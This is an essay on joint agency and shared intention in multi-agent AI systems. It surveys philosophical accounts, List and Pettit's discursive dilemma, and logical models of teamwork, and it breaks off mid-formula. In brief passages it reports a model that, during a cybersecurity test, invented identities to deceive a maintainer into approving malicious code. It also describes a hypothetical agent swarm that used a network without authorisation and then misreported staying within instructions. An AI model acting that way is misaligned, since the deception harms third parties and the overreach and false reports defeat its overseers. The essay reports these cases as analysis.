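# Joint Agency and Collective Intention in Multi-Agent AI Systems

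## What it means for AI agents to act together

Joint agency is the capacity of several agents to act together on a shared intention while each remains an agent in its own right. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are an everyday example. Philosophers developed most of the theory to explain how people act together, and logicians later formalized parts of it. The same questions now arise about software because developers increasingly run AI systems in groups. A multi-agent system consists of several artificial agents that act in a shared environment. Its members may pursue one goal together or coordinate their actions while pursuing separate goals, and sometimes the group as a whole behaves like an agent with its own goal.

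### Agents, crowds and organised groups

In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A*, an October 2026 interview, Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, named three conditions for being an agent. An agent has a representation of its environment, has goals, and can interact with its environment to pursue them. List's earlier *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* connects these conditions more exactly by requiring that the agent act on the basis of its representations and goals. For example, someone goes to the kitchen because they believe there is tea there and want some. Both the belief and the desire are needed to explain the action.

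These minimal conditions do not require consciousness, emotion or moral judgement, and List allows that animals and autonomous robots can meet them. They also do not require a brain or a single body, so a group could in principle meet them too.

Most groups are not agents themselves. List's example in the interview is a crowd flowing through a public space. The crowd may have emergent properties, which are patterns that arise from many separate movements, but only the individual walkers have destinations. A company, by contrast, collects information about its market and sets targets, and its staff act on both. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that saying such a body believes or wants something is more than metaphor. A group agent, in this sense, is a group that is itself an agent, with goals that need not be those of any member.

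On List's account, cooperation alone does not produce a group agent. Striking workers, or villagers who join forces to provide something for the whole village, may share intentions and bring about a result that none could reach alone, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. A company can remain an agent even when its members quarrel over its direction, provided that an observer still needs to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

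### Two robots and a table

Suppose two robots push against the same side of a heavy table in a warehouse, and the table slides towards the far wall. Their actions are coordinated, which means only that they fit together, whatever the cause. This fit could have four quite different causes.

Two robots' actions may fit together by accident. Suppose one robot is heading for its charger and the other for a shelf, and a table blocks both. Neither detects the other, and each pushes the table as it would any obstacle. The table moves because of their combined force.

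Now suppose each robot has a model of the other. Each has learned that the table is too heavy for one robot to move, so it waits until the other is in position and then pushes. They coordinate deliberately, but still for separate ends. If someone clears another path to the charger, the first robot leaves, and the second can't move the table.

In the third case the robots have a joint goal: each aims for the two of them to move the table to the far wall together. If the path to the charger is cleared, the first robot keeps pushing because the table has not reached the wall. If the second robot's wheels slip, the first has a reason to wait or help. A joint goal becomes a joint intention when commitments or interlocking plans bind the members to it. For example, one robot takes the left corner because the other plans to take the right, and neither drops out without notifying the other. Robots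 that act on such an intention exercise joint agency while remaining two separate agents.

A camera might record the same slide in all three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a human version from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain, people all over a park run to a shelter at its centre. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend. A robot's movements don't reveal its intentions. The charger matters in the example because an investigator can tell the cases apart by changing something and watching what the robots do next.

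In the fourth case, the pair is best described as a single agent. The first robot scores each possible push by predicting how near the wall it would leave the table, and its only goal is accuracy. The second robot makes the push with the best score, and its only goal is to get a good score. Neither robot has the goal of moving the table to the wall. Yet if someone drags the table to a new spot, the pair brings it to the wall from there too, and an observer who treats the two as one agent with that goal will predict their behavior correctly.

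*Actor-critic* systems are a standard type in reinforcement learning (training by reward). A critic learns to predict the reward that an action will bring, and an actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that neither part maximises the reward itself, but they prove that a one-step version of the whole system is equivalent to a single agent that maximises the reward.

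Accounts differ on what "best description" means. Jørgensen and colleagues take a behavioural view, in which a group counts as a collective agent when we can successfully predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed. For List, such predictive success is good evidence of agency, but a group is an agent only if it really has representations, goals and the capacity to act. The two views lead to the same conclusion about the robot pair, but could lead to different conclusions about a group whose every move an outside operator dictates. Treating such a group as goal-directed may predict its behaviour very well, even though the goal belongs to the operator.

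The third and fourth cases can also overlap. A company's board may plan together and so provide the joint agency through which the company acts. But a member of a group agent need not share its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student when the United States raised its physics funding to win the space race. The student takes the money and does rocket research but has no interest in beating the Soviet Union. Many parts of an AI system could likewise belong to a group agent without sharing its goal.

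### Language-model agents and their copies

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Alone, it is not an agent because, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, it has no memory and can only respond to prompts. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps toward a task. In the loop that *Sapien* (2026) describes, a control program called the harness gives the model its context, which includes the task and a record of previous tool calls and their results. The model then outputs the next call, such as one to read an email or make a bank transfer, or declares the task complete. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record and starts the next round. List's three conditions have rough counterparts here, with the context as representation, the task as goal, and the tools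 as the capacity to act.

Many of these loops can use one model at the same time, so another copy needs little more than the computing power to run it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises "swarms" of up to 100 sub-agents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think a future organisation that wanted about twenty times as many artificial researchers could probably have them within hours by diverting computing power from other work.

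Copies of one model are not automatically one agent, or even partners. Each has its own context, so one may have read a file that another has never opened, and their tasks may conflict. They may also act differently when given identical instructions. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) treats a data-analysis agent's choice of analysis as partly random even when the prompt and the data stay the same. The agent is reset and rerun many times to estimate how often it makes a given choice. A hundred copies could therefore fall under any of the four cases.

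### Why the distinctions matter

Agents that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. The actor-critic pair shows that such a difference in goals is possible in principle, but neither of the two harms Jørgensen and colleagues describe requires a super-agent. In their first example, competing agents use up a common resource, which can happen when each rationally pursues its own goals. In the second, agents carry out a cyberattack by combining abilities that are harmless separately. These agents might have a joint goal, or one agent might be using the others as tools.

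A group with no goal can also reach an outcome its members would not have chosen. In a study by Flint and colleagues, summarised by the Copenhagen research group NERDS (2026), language-model agents were paired at random and rewarded when both picked the same word. The agents saw only their own recent rounds and were not told that they belonged to a population. Some populations still settled on the word that their members individually disfavoured. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes from such findings that tests of individual agents do not reliably predict what agents will do as a group.

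The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If agents deplete a resource while pursuing separate ends, changing each agent's incentives may be enough. Agents with a joint intention depend on their commitments to one another, so cutting their communication could stop them. A group agent may have no faulty member to correct. In the table example, the robot that predicts and the robot that pushes both work as designed, so getting a different result requires changing the connection between them or what the first robot predicts.

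The other practical matter is assigning blame. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which a user lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest report that they stayed within the user's instructions, and the approval for one routing traces back to a copy that no one claims. Assigning fault first requires deciding how many agents there were, since the original and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen. List uses the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person or body can properly be held responsible, and thinks that AI systems can produce such gaps much as corporations do.

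### Group agency and collective intelligence

Collective intelligence concerns how well a group solves problems, not whether the group is an agent. In the interview, List describes a study from the 1990s by Nicholas Miller at the University of Maryland. Miller took a class's answers to multiple-choice exams and imagined an "aggregate student" who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better than the real students did on average. But the aggregate student had no goals and took no actions, and the real students took the exam individually, though in the same room.

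List attributes the result to Condorcet's jury theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that voters answer a yes-or-no question and that each is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. If that probability is 60%, a majority vote among three voters is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 voters about 98% of the time. Much of this improvement depends on the voters' independence. A hundred copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so the hundredth vote may add next to nothing. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group made from a single language model can outperform its members. They observe that the gains in today's AI groups often come from doing work in parallel, with little real specialisation.

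How a group combines its members' judgements also affects the quality of its decisions. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* reports that List and the economist Franz Dietrich have studied which methods lead a group to coherent and reliable conclusions. A poor method can waste what the members know. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* imagines a prediction market, whose prices are supposed to pool information, in which AI agents herd toward early signals and minority views disappear. But the quality of a group's decisions does not bear directly on whether it is an agent. A badly run company is still a group agent, even if it chooses worse than any of its directors would have alone.

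### Kinds of evidence

Conceptual and formal work can settle what would count as joint or group agency and what follows from a definition. The proof about actor-critic systems, for example, does this but does not show how often such systems arise by accident. Simulations can show whether a proposed mechanism is enough to produce a given pattern. Their builders choose the agents' rules, so a simulated pair that comes to share a goal is no evidence that language-model agents do so.

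To find out what causes a group of agents to behave as it does, researchers need controlled experiments on the language-model agents themselves, changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. Flint and colleagues varied the number of agents while keeping the model and the task the same, so they could attribute the change in outcome to group size. However, experiments usually confine agents to a narrow task. From the record of a real incident, researchers can learn what agents do when nobody has designed the situation to test their cooperation, but they have no comparison group. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) analyses an incident in which one agent came to direct hundreds of others, although nobody had assigned any of them a role. The population still did not act as one, since some agents declined to take part or challenged their peers.

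## Philosophical accounts of shared intention and group agency

Philosophers usually call a joint intention a shared intention. They disagree about what binds the members to it and how much of it must exist in each member's mind. Their examples are walks, trips and house painting, but the conditions they propose can also be used to check whether software agents share an intention.

### Intentions that begin with "we"

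In Searle's park case, the picnickers caught in the rain and the dancers differ in the form of their intentions. A picnicker intends something like "I am running to the shelter." A dancer intends that too, but only because of a further intention, roughly "we are performing this part of the piece." Searle calls this further intention a we-intention and takes it to be primitive, meaning that it does not reduce to individual intentions plus beliefs about other people.

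In 1988 Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that someone has the intention needed for acting together if they intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the group mutually believes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle's counterexample, a graduating class of business students who all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to pursue selfish interests and thereby do their part in helping humanity. They seem to meet the conditions, yet they don't act together, since each simply goes off to make money. Requiring each to intend their part in a *shared* activity would exclude them, but it would rely on the idea that the account was supposed to explain.

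A we-intention is still a state of one person. Searle accepts that someone can push a stalled car thinking "we are pushing the car" when the apparent partner is only stretching before a run, or is a hallucination. So whether people act together must depend on how their intentions relate, and Searle says little about that. If one person's we-intention is for the pair to go to the beach and the other's is for them to work in the library, they have no shared intention. Seumas Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, argues that joint action does not need special we-intentions at all.

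Searle's conditions for collective intention don't require obligation, common knowledge or even a real partner, which makes them hard to test in an artificial agent. A log in which a robot writes "we are moving the table" is almost no evidence of a collective intention, because language models readily produce plural pronouns. Searle also held that running a program is never enough for having intentions, so on his view no language-model agent would qualify. Someone who judges intentions by their effects could still test whether the "we" affects the robot's behavior, for example by telling the robot that its partner does not exist and checking whether it acts differently.

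### Plans that interlock

Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention without a new kind of mental state. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) starts with one person's plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan creates a need for an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris, but leaves open matters such as how to get from the airport to the house. Bratman holds that intentions are parts of such plans, and that a rational planner keeps them consistent, finds means to carry them out, and does not reconsider them without a reason.

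Now suppose that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. Bratman builds it from five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. (Throwing the other into the boot of the car does not qualify.)
3. Each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
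4. Each one's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Sub-plans mesh when the participants can carry them all out. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it. People can share an intention while having different reasons for it. For example, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even though each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

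The ordinary rationality of each planner then explains why they help each other. Each traveller's intention includes the other's participation, so if one needs help with the luggage, the other has to help or fail to take a necessary means to their own end.

The philosopher David Velleman raised the difficulty for the first condition that people can only intend what they take to be theirs to settle, and what two people do together is not for either of them to settle alone. Bratman replies that people can intend something that depends on factors outside their control if they can reliably predict those factors. Someone can intend to work on their tan this afternoon if they can reasonably predict sunshine. Likewise, each traveller can intend the joint trip if they can be confident that the other will keep intending it as long as they do, which the fourth condition supplies. Some philosophers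 doubt that treating a partner like the weather is compatible with acting *with* them, but predicting that a friend will turn up still leaves the decision to the friend.

A second complaint is that intentions about other people's intentions and sub-plans demand too much of limited minds. Bratman answers that these intentions may be tacit, and show up only as a disposition to help, adjust, and feel annoyed at having let the other down. He also claims only that the five conditions are sufficient. Other mechanisms could serve the same function, so a robot that fails the conditions might still be acting jointly.

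To meet these conditions, an artificial member would need persisting plans and some theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. A task list that a language-model agent writes and consults at later steps is a rough counterpart of such a plan. It works like an intention if it leads the agent to look for ways to complete the tasks and to reject conflicting options. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a possible example of theory of mind, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. Attempting this would be hard without some working model of what the maintainer would believe, although deceiving someone is nearly the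 opposite of meshing plans with them.

Openness may be easier for machines to achieve than for people. Bratman's 1993 version, as quoted in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, required common knowledge, in which each participant knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The 2022 version requires only that each participant be able to find out the relevant facts, and two agents that read and write one plan file come close to meeting this requirement. For a short task, current agents seem able to meet all five conditions. The fourth is the one to test, by telling one agent that the other has dropped the plan. An agent with a joint intention should then reconsider its own part, while one that is merely following its task list will carry on.

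### What partners owe each other

Margaret Gilbert thinks that no combination of personal intentions accounts for what partners in a shared activity owe each other. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines that Jack Smith falls in beside Sue Jones as she walks alone. Each privately wants the two of them to go on walking side by side, but they are not yet out for a walk together. Gilbert thinks that something would still be missing even if these wishes became common knowledge. If Jack drew ahead, Sue might think him foolish for defeating his own purpose, but she would have no standing to rebuke him. If they really were walking together, she could call out "Jack!" with some impatience, and both would understand that she had a right to.

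Gilbert traces this right to a joint commitment. In the basic case, each party openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, in conditions of common knowledge. When Jack asks Sue if he may join her and she says that would be nice, the commitment binds both at once. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) defines a collective goal as one that the parties are jointly committed to endorse "as a body", so that their separate actions emulate those of a single endorser. People act together when each acts in light of such a commitment to fulfil it. No party can cancel the commitment alone, so anyone who wants to leave needs the others to agree, unless the parties understood from the start that each could stop at will.

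On Gilbert's account, two people can have a collective goal that neither wants to reach. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together, but Marta plans to end the walk halfway by provoking a quarrel, and José plans to end it by complaining about his knee. Getting to the bank is still their collective goal on Gilbert's account, but they have no joint intention under Bratman's conditions because neither intends that they get there. Bratman's account is more useful here for predicting where the pair will end up, while Gilbert's is more useful for determining who is entitled to complain afterwards.

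Bratman's main objection to Gilbert's account is that people can act together without owing each other anything. If two people pillage a village together and one is lazy, the other can hardly have a moral claim to more effort. Members of a string quartet who have read Ayn Rand might insist that they have no obligations to each other and still play together, each adjusting to the others. Gilbert replies that the obligations are not moral ones. The harder-working pillager has the standing to demand more effort, though nobody ought to make such a demand or obey it. This answers the pillaging example, but it leaves little to support the obligations except people's sense that such demands are appropriate.

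Ordinary intuitions are shaky evidence that joint action requires commitment. In the experiments in *Intuitions about joint commitment*, untrained participants responded to controlled scenarios. Their answers suggested links between commitment and joint action but did not support the view that commitment is essential to it, at least from the agents' own perspective. This result matters more for Gilbert's account than for Bratman's, because Gilbert sets out to describe ordinary people's idea of acting together.

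Two software agents can easily imitate the outward signs of a joint commitment by exchanging messages of readiness, storing them where both can read them, asking before withdrawing, and protesting when the other stops. Since Gilbert's obligations are not moral, an agent can have them without being a moral agent, but it must have a will that it can bind. An agent that writes "I commit" may only be reproducing how people write. At a minimum, the commitment should affect what the agent does when a better option turns up and its partner has not released it.

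Gilbert also holds that people can commit themselves through the decisions of one designated member. This resembles a common arrangement in which one language-model agent assigns work to others. But Gilbert requires the others to have first expressed readiness to be bound by the designated member's decisions, and an agent that starts up with instructions to obey has not done so.

### Acting as a group member

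Tuomela later moved away from the reductive account that Searle attacked. In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, he distinguishes acting in the I-mode, as a private person, from acting in the we-mode, as a member of a group. For example, if a club plans to paint its clubhouse, a member acting in the we-mode paints because that is the club's plan, and needs no private reason for wanting it painted.

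Tuomela gives three criteria for the we-mode. Members act for a group reason, one that comes from the group's goals. They satisfy a collectivity condition, which Preyer and Peter describe as "necessarily being in the same boat". They also have a collective commitment, which binds them to the goal and to one another as members. The group's *ethos*, its central goals, beliefs and practices, underlies all three criteria.

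The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objects that ordinary individual intentions could satisfy all three, because people who jointly intend to do something have at least tacitly agreed on a goal and so already act for the group's interests. Tuomela replies that a group's reason can change while the members' private reasons stay the same, and that the group survives when members are replaced. He also expects members who see a situation from the group's point of view to be less tempted to free-ride, and more reluctant to leave, than people who merely share a goal. This last reply is testable, but it is weaker than it looks because Tuomela concedes that individual commitments may last as well if they rest on a normative agreement, and Ludwig appeals to an agreement.

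Parts of the we-mode suit language-model agents well. A developer can write the team's goal into every agent's context and replace an agent halfway through a task with a copy that takes over its role. The developer cannot as easily supply the members' own acceptance of the group, which Tuomela thinks makes a collection of people "our group". To test for the we-mode, an experimenter could offer one agent a private reward for shirking. An agent in the we-mode should keep working, but so should one that simply follows instructions, so the experimenter would also have to change the group's plan and see whether the agent's reasons change with it.

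### Less demanding accounts

Small children act together before they can reason much about one another's beliefs. Several philosophers have therefore looked for conditions for joint action that a simpler mind could meet, and some of these conditions also suit machines.

Elisabeth Pacherie calls one such proposal "shared intention lite". Each person thinks of themselves as a member of a team and believes that the other does too. Each works out which action would be best for the team, and therefore intends to do their own part in it. This way of choosing is called team reasoning. It requires a belief about the partner, but no intentions about the partner's intentions or sub-plans. A language-model agent could write out these steps, but finding out whether the written steps produced the action would require a separate test.

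Stephen Butterfill's account of parallel planning requires even less of the agents. Each agent plans both agents' actions and then carries out its own share. If the two plans match, the actions fit together without either agent having to think about what the other is planning. For example, two robots might each work out that one of them should take the left corner of a table and the other the right. Copies of one model are likely to solve the same problem in the same way, which can help their plans match, but two identical robots may also each conclude "I take the left corner" and collide. The plans have to agree on who does what, so something must distinguish the copies.

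One could also replace intention with guidance. Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is purposive when the creature guides it, meaning that it corrects the movement or is ready to, and he applied this even to a spider. Two robots could count as jointly guiding a table if each compensates for whatever pushes the table off course, including the other's mistakes. Current robots can do this, and it is easy to check by nudging the table. But a pair of robots with a joint goal and the predictor-and-pusher pair that behaves like a single agent would both pass, so the test can show that a movement is guided but not whether one agent or two are guiding it.

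Anna Strasser has argued that artificial systems can take part in joint action without being full intentional agents. Her examples are asymmetric partnerships in which the human satisfies demanding conditions and the machine only minimal ones, much as an adult can build a tower with a toddler. The line between partners and tools need not be arbitrary, because a machine, unlike a hammer, can track what the human is doing and adapt to it. The argument gives less support to joint agency among machines alone, because no member of such a group satisfies the demanding conditions.

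### Groups with views of their own

Butterfill (2025) argues that philosophers have wrongly treated their main strategies for explaining shared agency as rival descriptions of the same thing. On this view, some cases require a plural subject like Gilbert's, some a reduction to individuals like Bratman's, and some an aggregate subject, or group agent. The best-known theory of group agents, by List and Pettit, is based on a problem about voting.

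*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
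| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. By majority vote, the court holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because the majorities on contract and breach include different judges. Judges 1 and 3 accept the contract, judges 2 and 3 accept the breach, and only judge 3 accepts both. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

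List and Pettit prove that no voting rule, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements, closed under logical consequence, if it accepts any combination of rational individual judgements, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition in the same way. The table shows why for three members. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so a rule that meets these conditions must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, because a contract and a breach together make the defendant liable. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because it means holding the defendant liable with no contract and no breach.

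So a group has to give something up. It can let one member decide, which means giving up equality. It can require a larger majority, which for three propositions means more than two thirds, but then this court would decide nothing, since every answer has exactly two votes out of three. It can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Under this premise-driven procedure, the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Or it can keep the majority's verdict and overrule the majority on one premise. Under either of the last two options, the court is consistent but holds a view that most of its members reject.

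A group can be committed to a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each premise (that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, that the loss is bearable) has two supporters, but nobody accepts all three, so everyone opposes the sacrifice. The premise-driven procedure still commits the group to it, because a majority accepts each premise.

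Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face the discursive dilemma and must keep its judgments consistent as a group. For example, a party that promised lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June cannot ignore those promises when it votes in September. Pettit concludes that a group that does this is a subject with beliefs and intentions of its own.

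The sceptical answer is that the members themselves may be keeping the group consistent. If each of them intends it to stay consistent, their intentions explain its consistency without a group mind. Pettit can fairly respond that the members' opinions on liability determine the court's verdict only in combination with the procedure, since the same three judges produce opposite verdicts under different rules. But the members can also manipulate the procedure. If judge 1 wants the defendant to go free, judge 1 need only vote dishonestly that there was no contract. That premise then loses its majority, and the view attributed to the court itself is the one judge 1 wanted.

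This kind of agency requires very little of artificial members. Three language-model agents could each answer the two premise questions while a short program counts the answers, derives the verdict and acts on it. The agents need no theory of mind, common knowledge or obligations, and none has to know that the others exist. No member would intend the group to be consistent, so the sceptic would have to attribute that intention to the developer who wrote the program. To be an agent, as well as a consistent verdict, the group would need goals on which it acts and a record that keeps its new judgements consistent with earlier ones.

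### AI groups in a typology of agency

Fourie's August 2026 typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. For collective agency, Fourie contrasts two views of the corporation. Peter French argued that a corporation is itself an agent because its organisational chart and decision rules turn individual acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members. In his view, people have real intentions because each has a conscious mind, whereas a group has only "as if" intentions. This objection is much weaker when the members are AI agents, because if they are not conscious either, Velasquez has no reason to treat their intentions as more real than the group's.

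Of the eight combinations, Fourie classes collective, legal, non-human agency as conventional, because corporations already own property and enter contracts. Collective, moral, non-human agency is contested. Corporations fit the conventional class because the law grants them a status, which AI agents do not acquire just by working in a group. The three dimensions also do not cover how a group's members are connected, so two robots with a joint intention and two that together form a single agent would both count as collective and non-human.

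## Joint goals defined in logic and game theory

Around 1990, AI researchers began to define teamwork in ways that could guide the design of machines. A programmer needs to know what each team member must believe, when it must send a message and when it may stop, but the philosophical accounts leave much of this unspecified. Several researchers used logic to define a shared goal in terms of the members' own beliefs and goals. Others, working in game theory, asked how a team member should reason when choosing an action.

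### Why a convoy needs more than two intentions

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers, A and B. A knows the way to B's house and leads until B recognises the road. If each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this, they roughly fit Tuomela and Miller's 1988 account, which Searle criticised using the example of the business graduates. Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but it can be false.

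The arrangement can break down when either driver learns something privately or suspects that the other has, so Levesque and colleagues conclude that "individual intentions do not a convoy make." If A realises that they have forgotten where B lives, A can no longer intend to lead B there, and nothing stops A from speeding off. Once B recognises the road, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, A might make a turn, and B might wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. Or B might stop with engine trouble, and A might assume that B now knows the way and drive on. B might even keep driving a failing car for fear of how A would interpret a stop.

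### The joint persistent goal

Their own definition builds on the commitment of a single agent. An agent has a *persistent goal* p if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true or can never be true. The definition also includes the agent's reason for the goal, q, and the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. For example, a robot fetching a ladder because someone wants to change a light bulb can stop if it comes to believe that nobody wants the bulb changed any more.

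Levesque and colleagues explain why this definition can't be extended to a team just by replacing "the agent believes" with "the members mutually believe". A member who privately learns that p is impossible has to drop p as a goal, because a rational agent does not pursue what it believes can't happen. But the team's goal was supposed to last until all the members mutually believed that p was impossible, and they don't yet. Under the modified definition, only a team whose members never make private discoveries could have a joint commitment.

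They therefore let the members expect less of each other. Each can assume only that the others have p as a *weak goal*, which later authors call a weak achievement goal. A member has this weak goal if one of the following is true:

- It believes that p is not yet true, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is already true, and wants the team to mutually believe this.
- It believes that p can never be true, and wants the team to mutually believe this.

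A team has a *joint persistent goal* p, for the reason q, when:

1. The members mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. They will go on mutually believing that each has p as at least a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false.

The 1990 definition covers two agents, and its weak goal leaves out a member who privately learns that q is false. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* restates the definition for whole teams and requires such a member to tell the others that the goal has become irrelevant.

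Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal gives each member p as a persistent goal of its own, so a member cannot drop p merely because it suspects that a partner has. They argue that this persistence is rational because each member can count on the others to tell it if it is wasting its time. If members quit at the first doubt, the team would break up whenever one of them became uncertain.

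A *joint intention*, in their terms, is a group's joint persistent goal to have performed an action together while mutually believing throughout that they were performing it. This explains why people say "ready" before lifting something and "uh-huh" while someone gives them directions. Each member's commitment to its own part depends on what the partner does. For example, someone who agreed to help lift a piano may refuse to lift one end if nobody can lift the other.

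On Gilbert's account, someone who wants to leave a shared walk normally needs the other's agreement. Under this definition, a member with a joint persistent goal may stop pursuing it without the others' agreement as soon as it believes the goal is impossible, though it must then tell them. It may not stop just because it would prefer to do something else, unless the team has written that exception into q.

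### When one agent learns that the mission is impossible

Suppose three robots, a scout, a loader and a driver, have the joint persistent goal of getting a crate of medicine to a village by nightfall. Their reason, q, is that the village needs the medicine. The scout flies ahead and finds that the only bridge has collapsed.

The scout now believes that the crate can never arrive in time, so it drops that goal. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal then ends, because one member no longer wants what the team was committed to. The loader and the driver don't know this and rightly carry on. But the scout still has the weak goal, which is now for all three to mutually believe that the mission is impossible. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new goal is itself persistent, so the scout cannot simply fly home.

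Suppose the scout's first message reaches only the driver. The loader is still packing, and the driver now has to make the news known too. If the scout and the driver each left it to the other to tell the loader, both would break their commitment. They are released from it only when all three robots mutually believe that the crate cannot arrive, for example after a broadcast that each robot acknowledges to the other two.

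The driver might instead reply that there is a ford upstream. If the robots never agree about the ford, they never reach the mutual belief that would release them. Levesque and colleagues assume that the members will eventually agree, but they also suggest using q to release members who do not. The team can include in q that a deadline has not passed or that no unresolvable disagreement has arisen. The commitment then ends when the members mutually believe that this part of q has become false.

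An experimenter could run the same case on software agents by giving one of them private evidence that the task is impossible. A single report from that agent would be weak evidence of a joint goal, since developers often instruct agents to report obstacles. Blocking the first report would be more informative, because an agent with the goal of informing its teammates should notice that one of them is still working and try again.

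### SharedPlans and group decisions

Team members who share a goal can still choose incompatible ways of reaching it and undo each other's work. The SharedPlans theory, which Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus set out in full in 1996, therefore covers the team's plan as well as its goal.

The theory uses two kinds of intention. An agent *intends to* do its own actions. It *intends that* something hold when it is committed to an outcome that may depend on others, such as a teammate's success. This second attitude leads it to look for ways to help. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, agents have a SharedPlan for an activity if and only if they have:

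1. individual intentions that the group perform the activity;
2. a mutual belief in a recipe for it, which may be partial (a recipe is a set of actions and constraints that together amount to doing the activity);
3. individual or group plans for the steps in the recipe;
4. intentions that whoever has been given a step succeed in it;
5. if the plan is still partial, a commitment to complete it through group decisions.

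Suppose two friends have agreed to see a film but have not chosen one. Their plan is partial, and they are committed to choosing the film together. If one agrees to buy the tickets, the other intends that the purchase succeed, and so has a reason to share a discount code. The other must believe that the buyer has some way to pay, but doesn't need to know what it is.

Luke Hunsberger found a gap in the theory while building agents that followed it. Members could reach a decision together without changing their own intentions to match. Grosz and Hunsberger close the gap with two requirements. First, the members' intentions about the group's activity must have the same content. If one agent intends that they cook dinner today at seven and another intends that they cook tomorrow at nine, they will not cook together. Second, members may change these intentions only as the group decides, which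 rules out changes by one member or a faction. Each decision then obliges every member to update its intentions.

People can often combine their individual choices into a group decision informally, but computer agents need an exact rule for doing so. List and Pettit's result about voting implies that a team that takes separate majority votes on linked questions, such as the route, the load and the arrival time, could commit to a plan it cannot carry out.

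Grosz and Hunsberger believe their model reconciles Bratman's account with Gilbert's. In their model, intentions are individual and obligations come from group decisions. However, a decision can oblige only members who accept the procedure that produced it. Gilbert could reply that accepting a procedure together is itself a joint commitment.

### STEAM, a team of simulated pilots

In the 1990s, Tambe used both theories to improve teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The developers had first written coordination rules by hand for this task, but these failed in unexpected ways in 1995 and 1996. In one case, a commander ended an engagement and flew home without the rest of its company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

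In response, Tambe built STEAM, which added about 300 general rules for teamwork. Before starting a team task, the pilots exchanged requests and confirmations to establish a joint intention. A pilot that discovered a reason to end the task had to tell the team before ending it. If losing one member made the task impossible, the others looked for a substitute.

Sending every message that the theory calls for would have been slow, and in hostile territory dangerous. A STEAM agent therefore reported the end of a task only when

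t × M > C,

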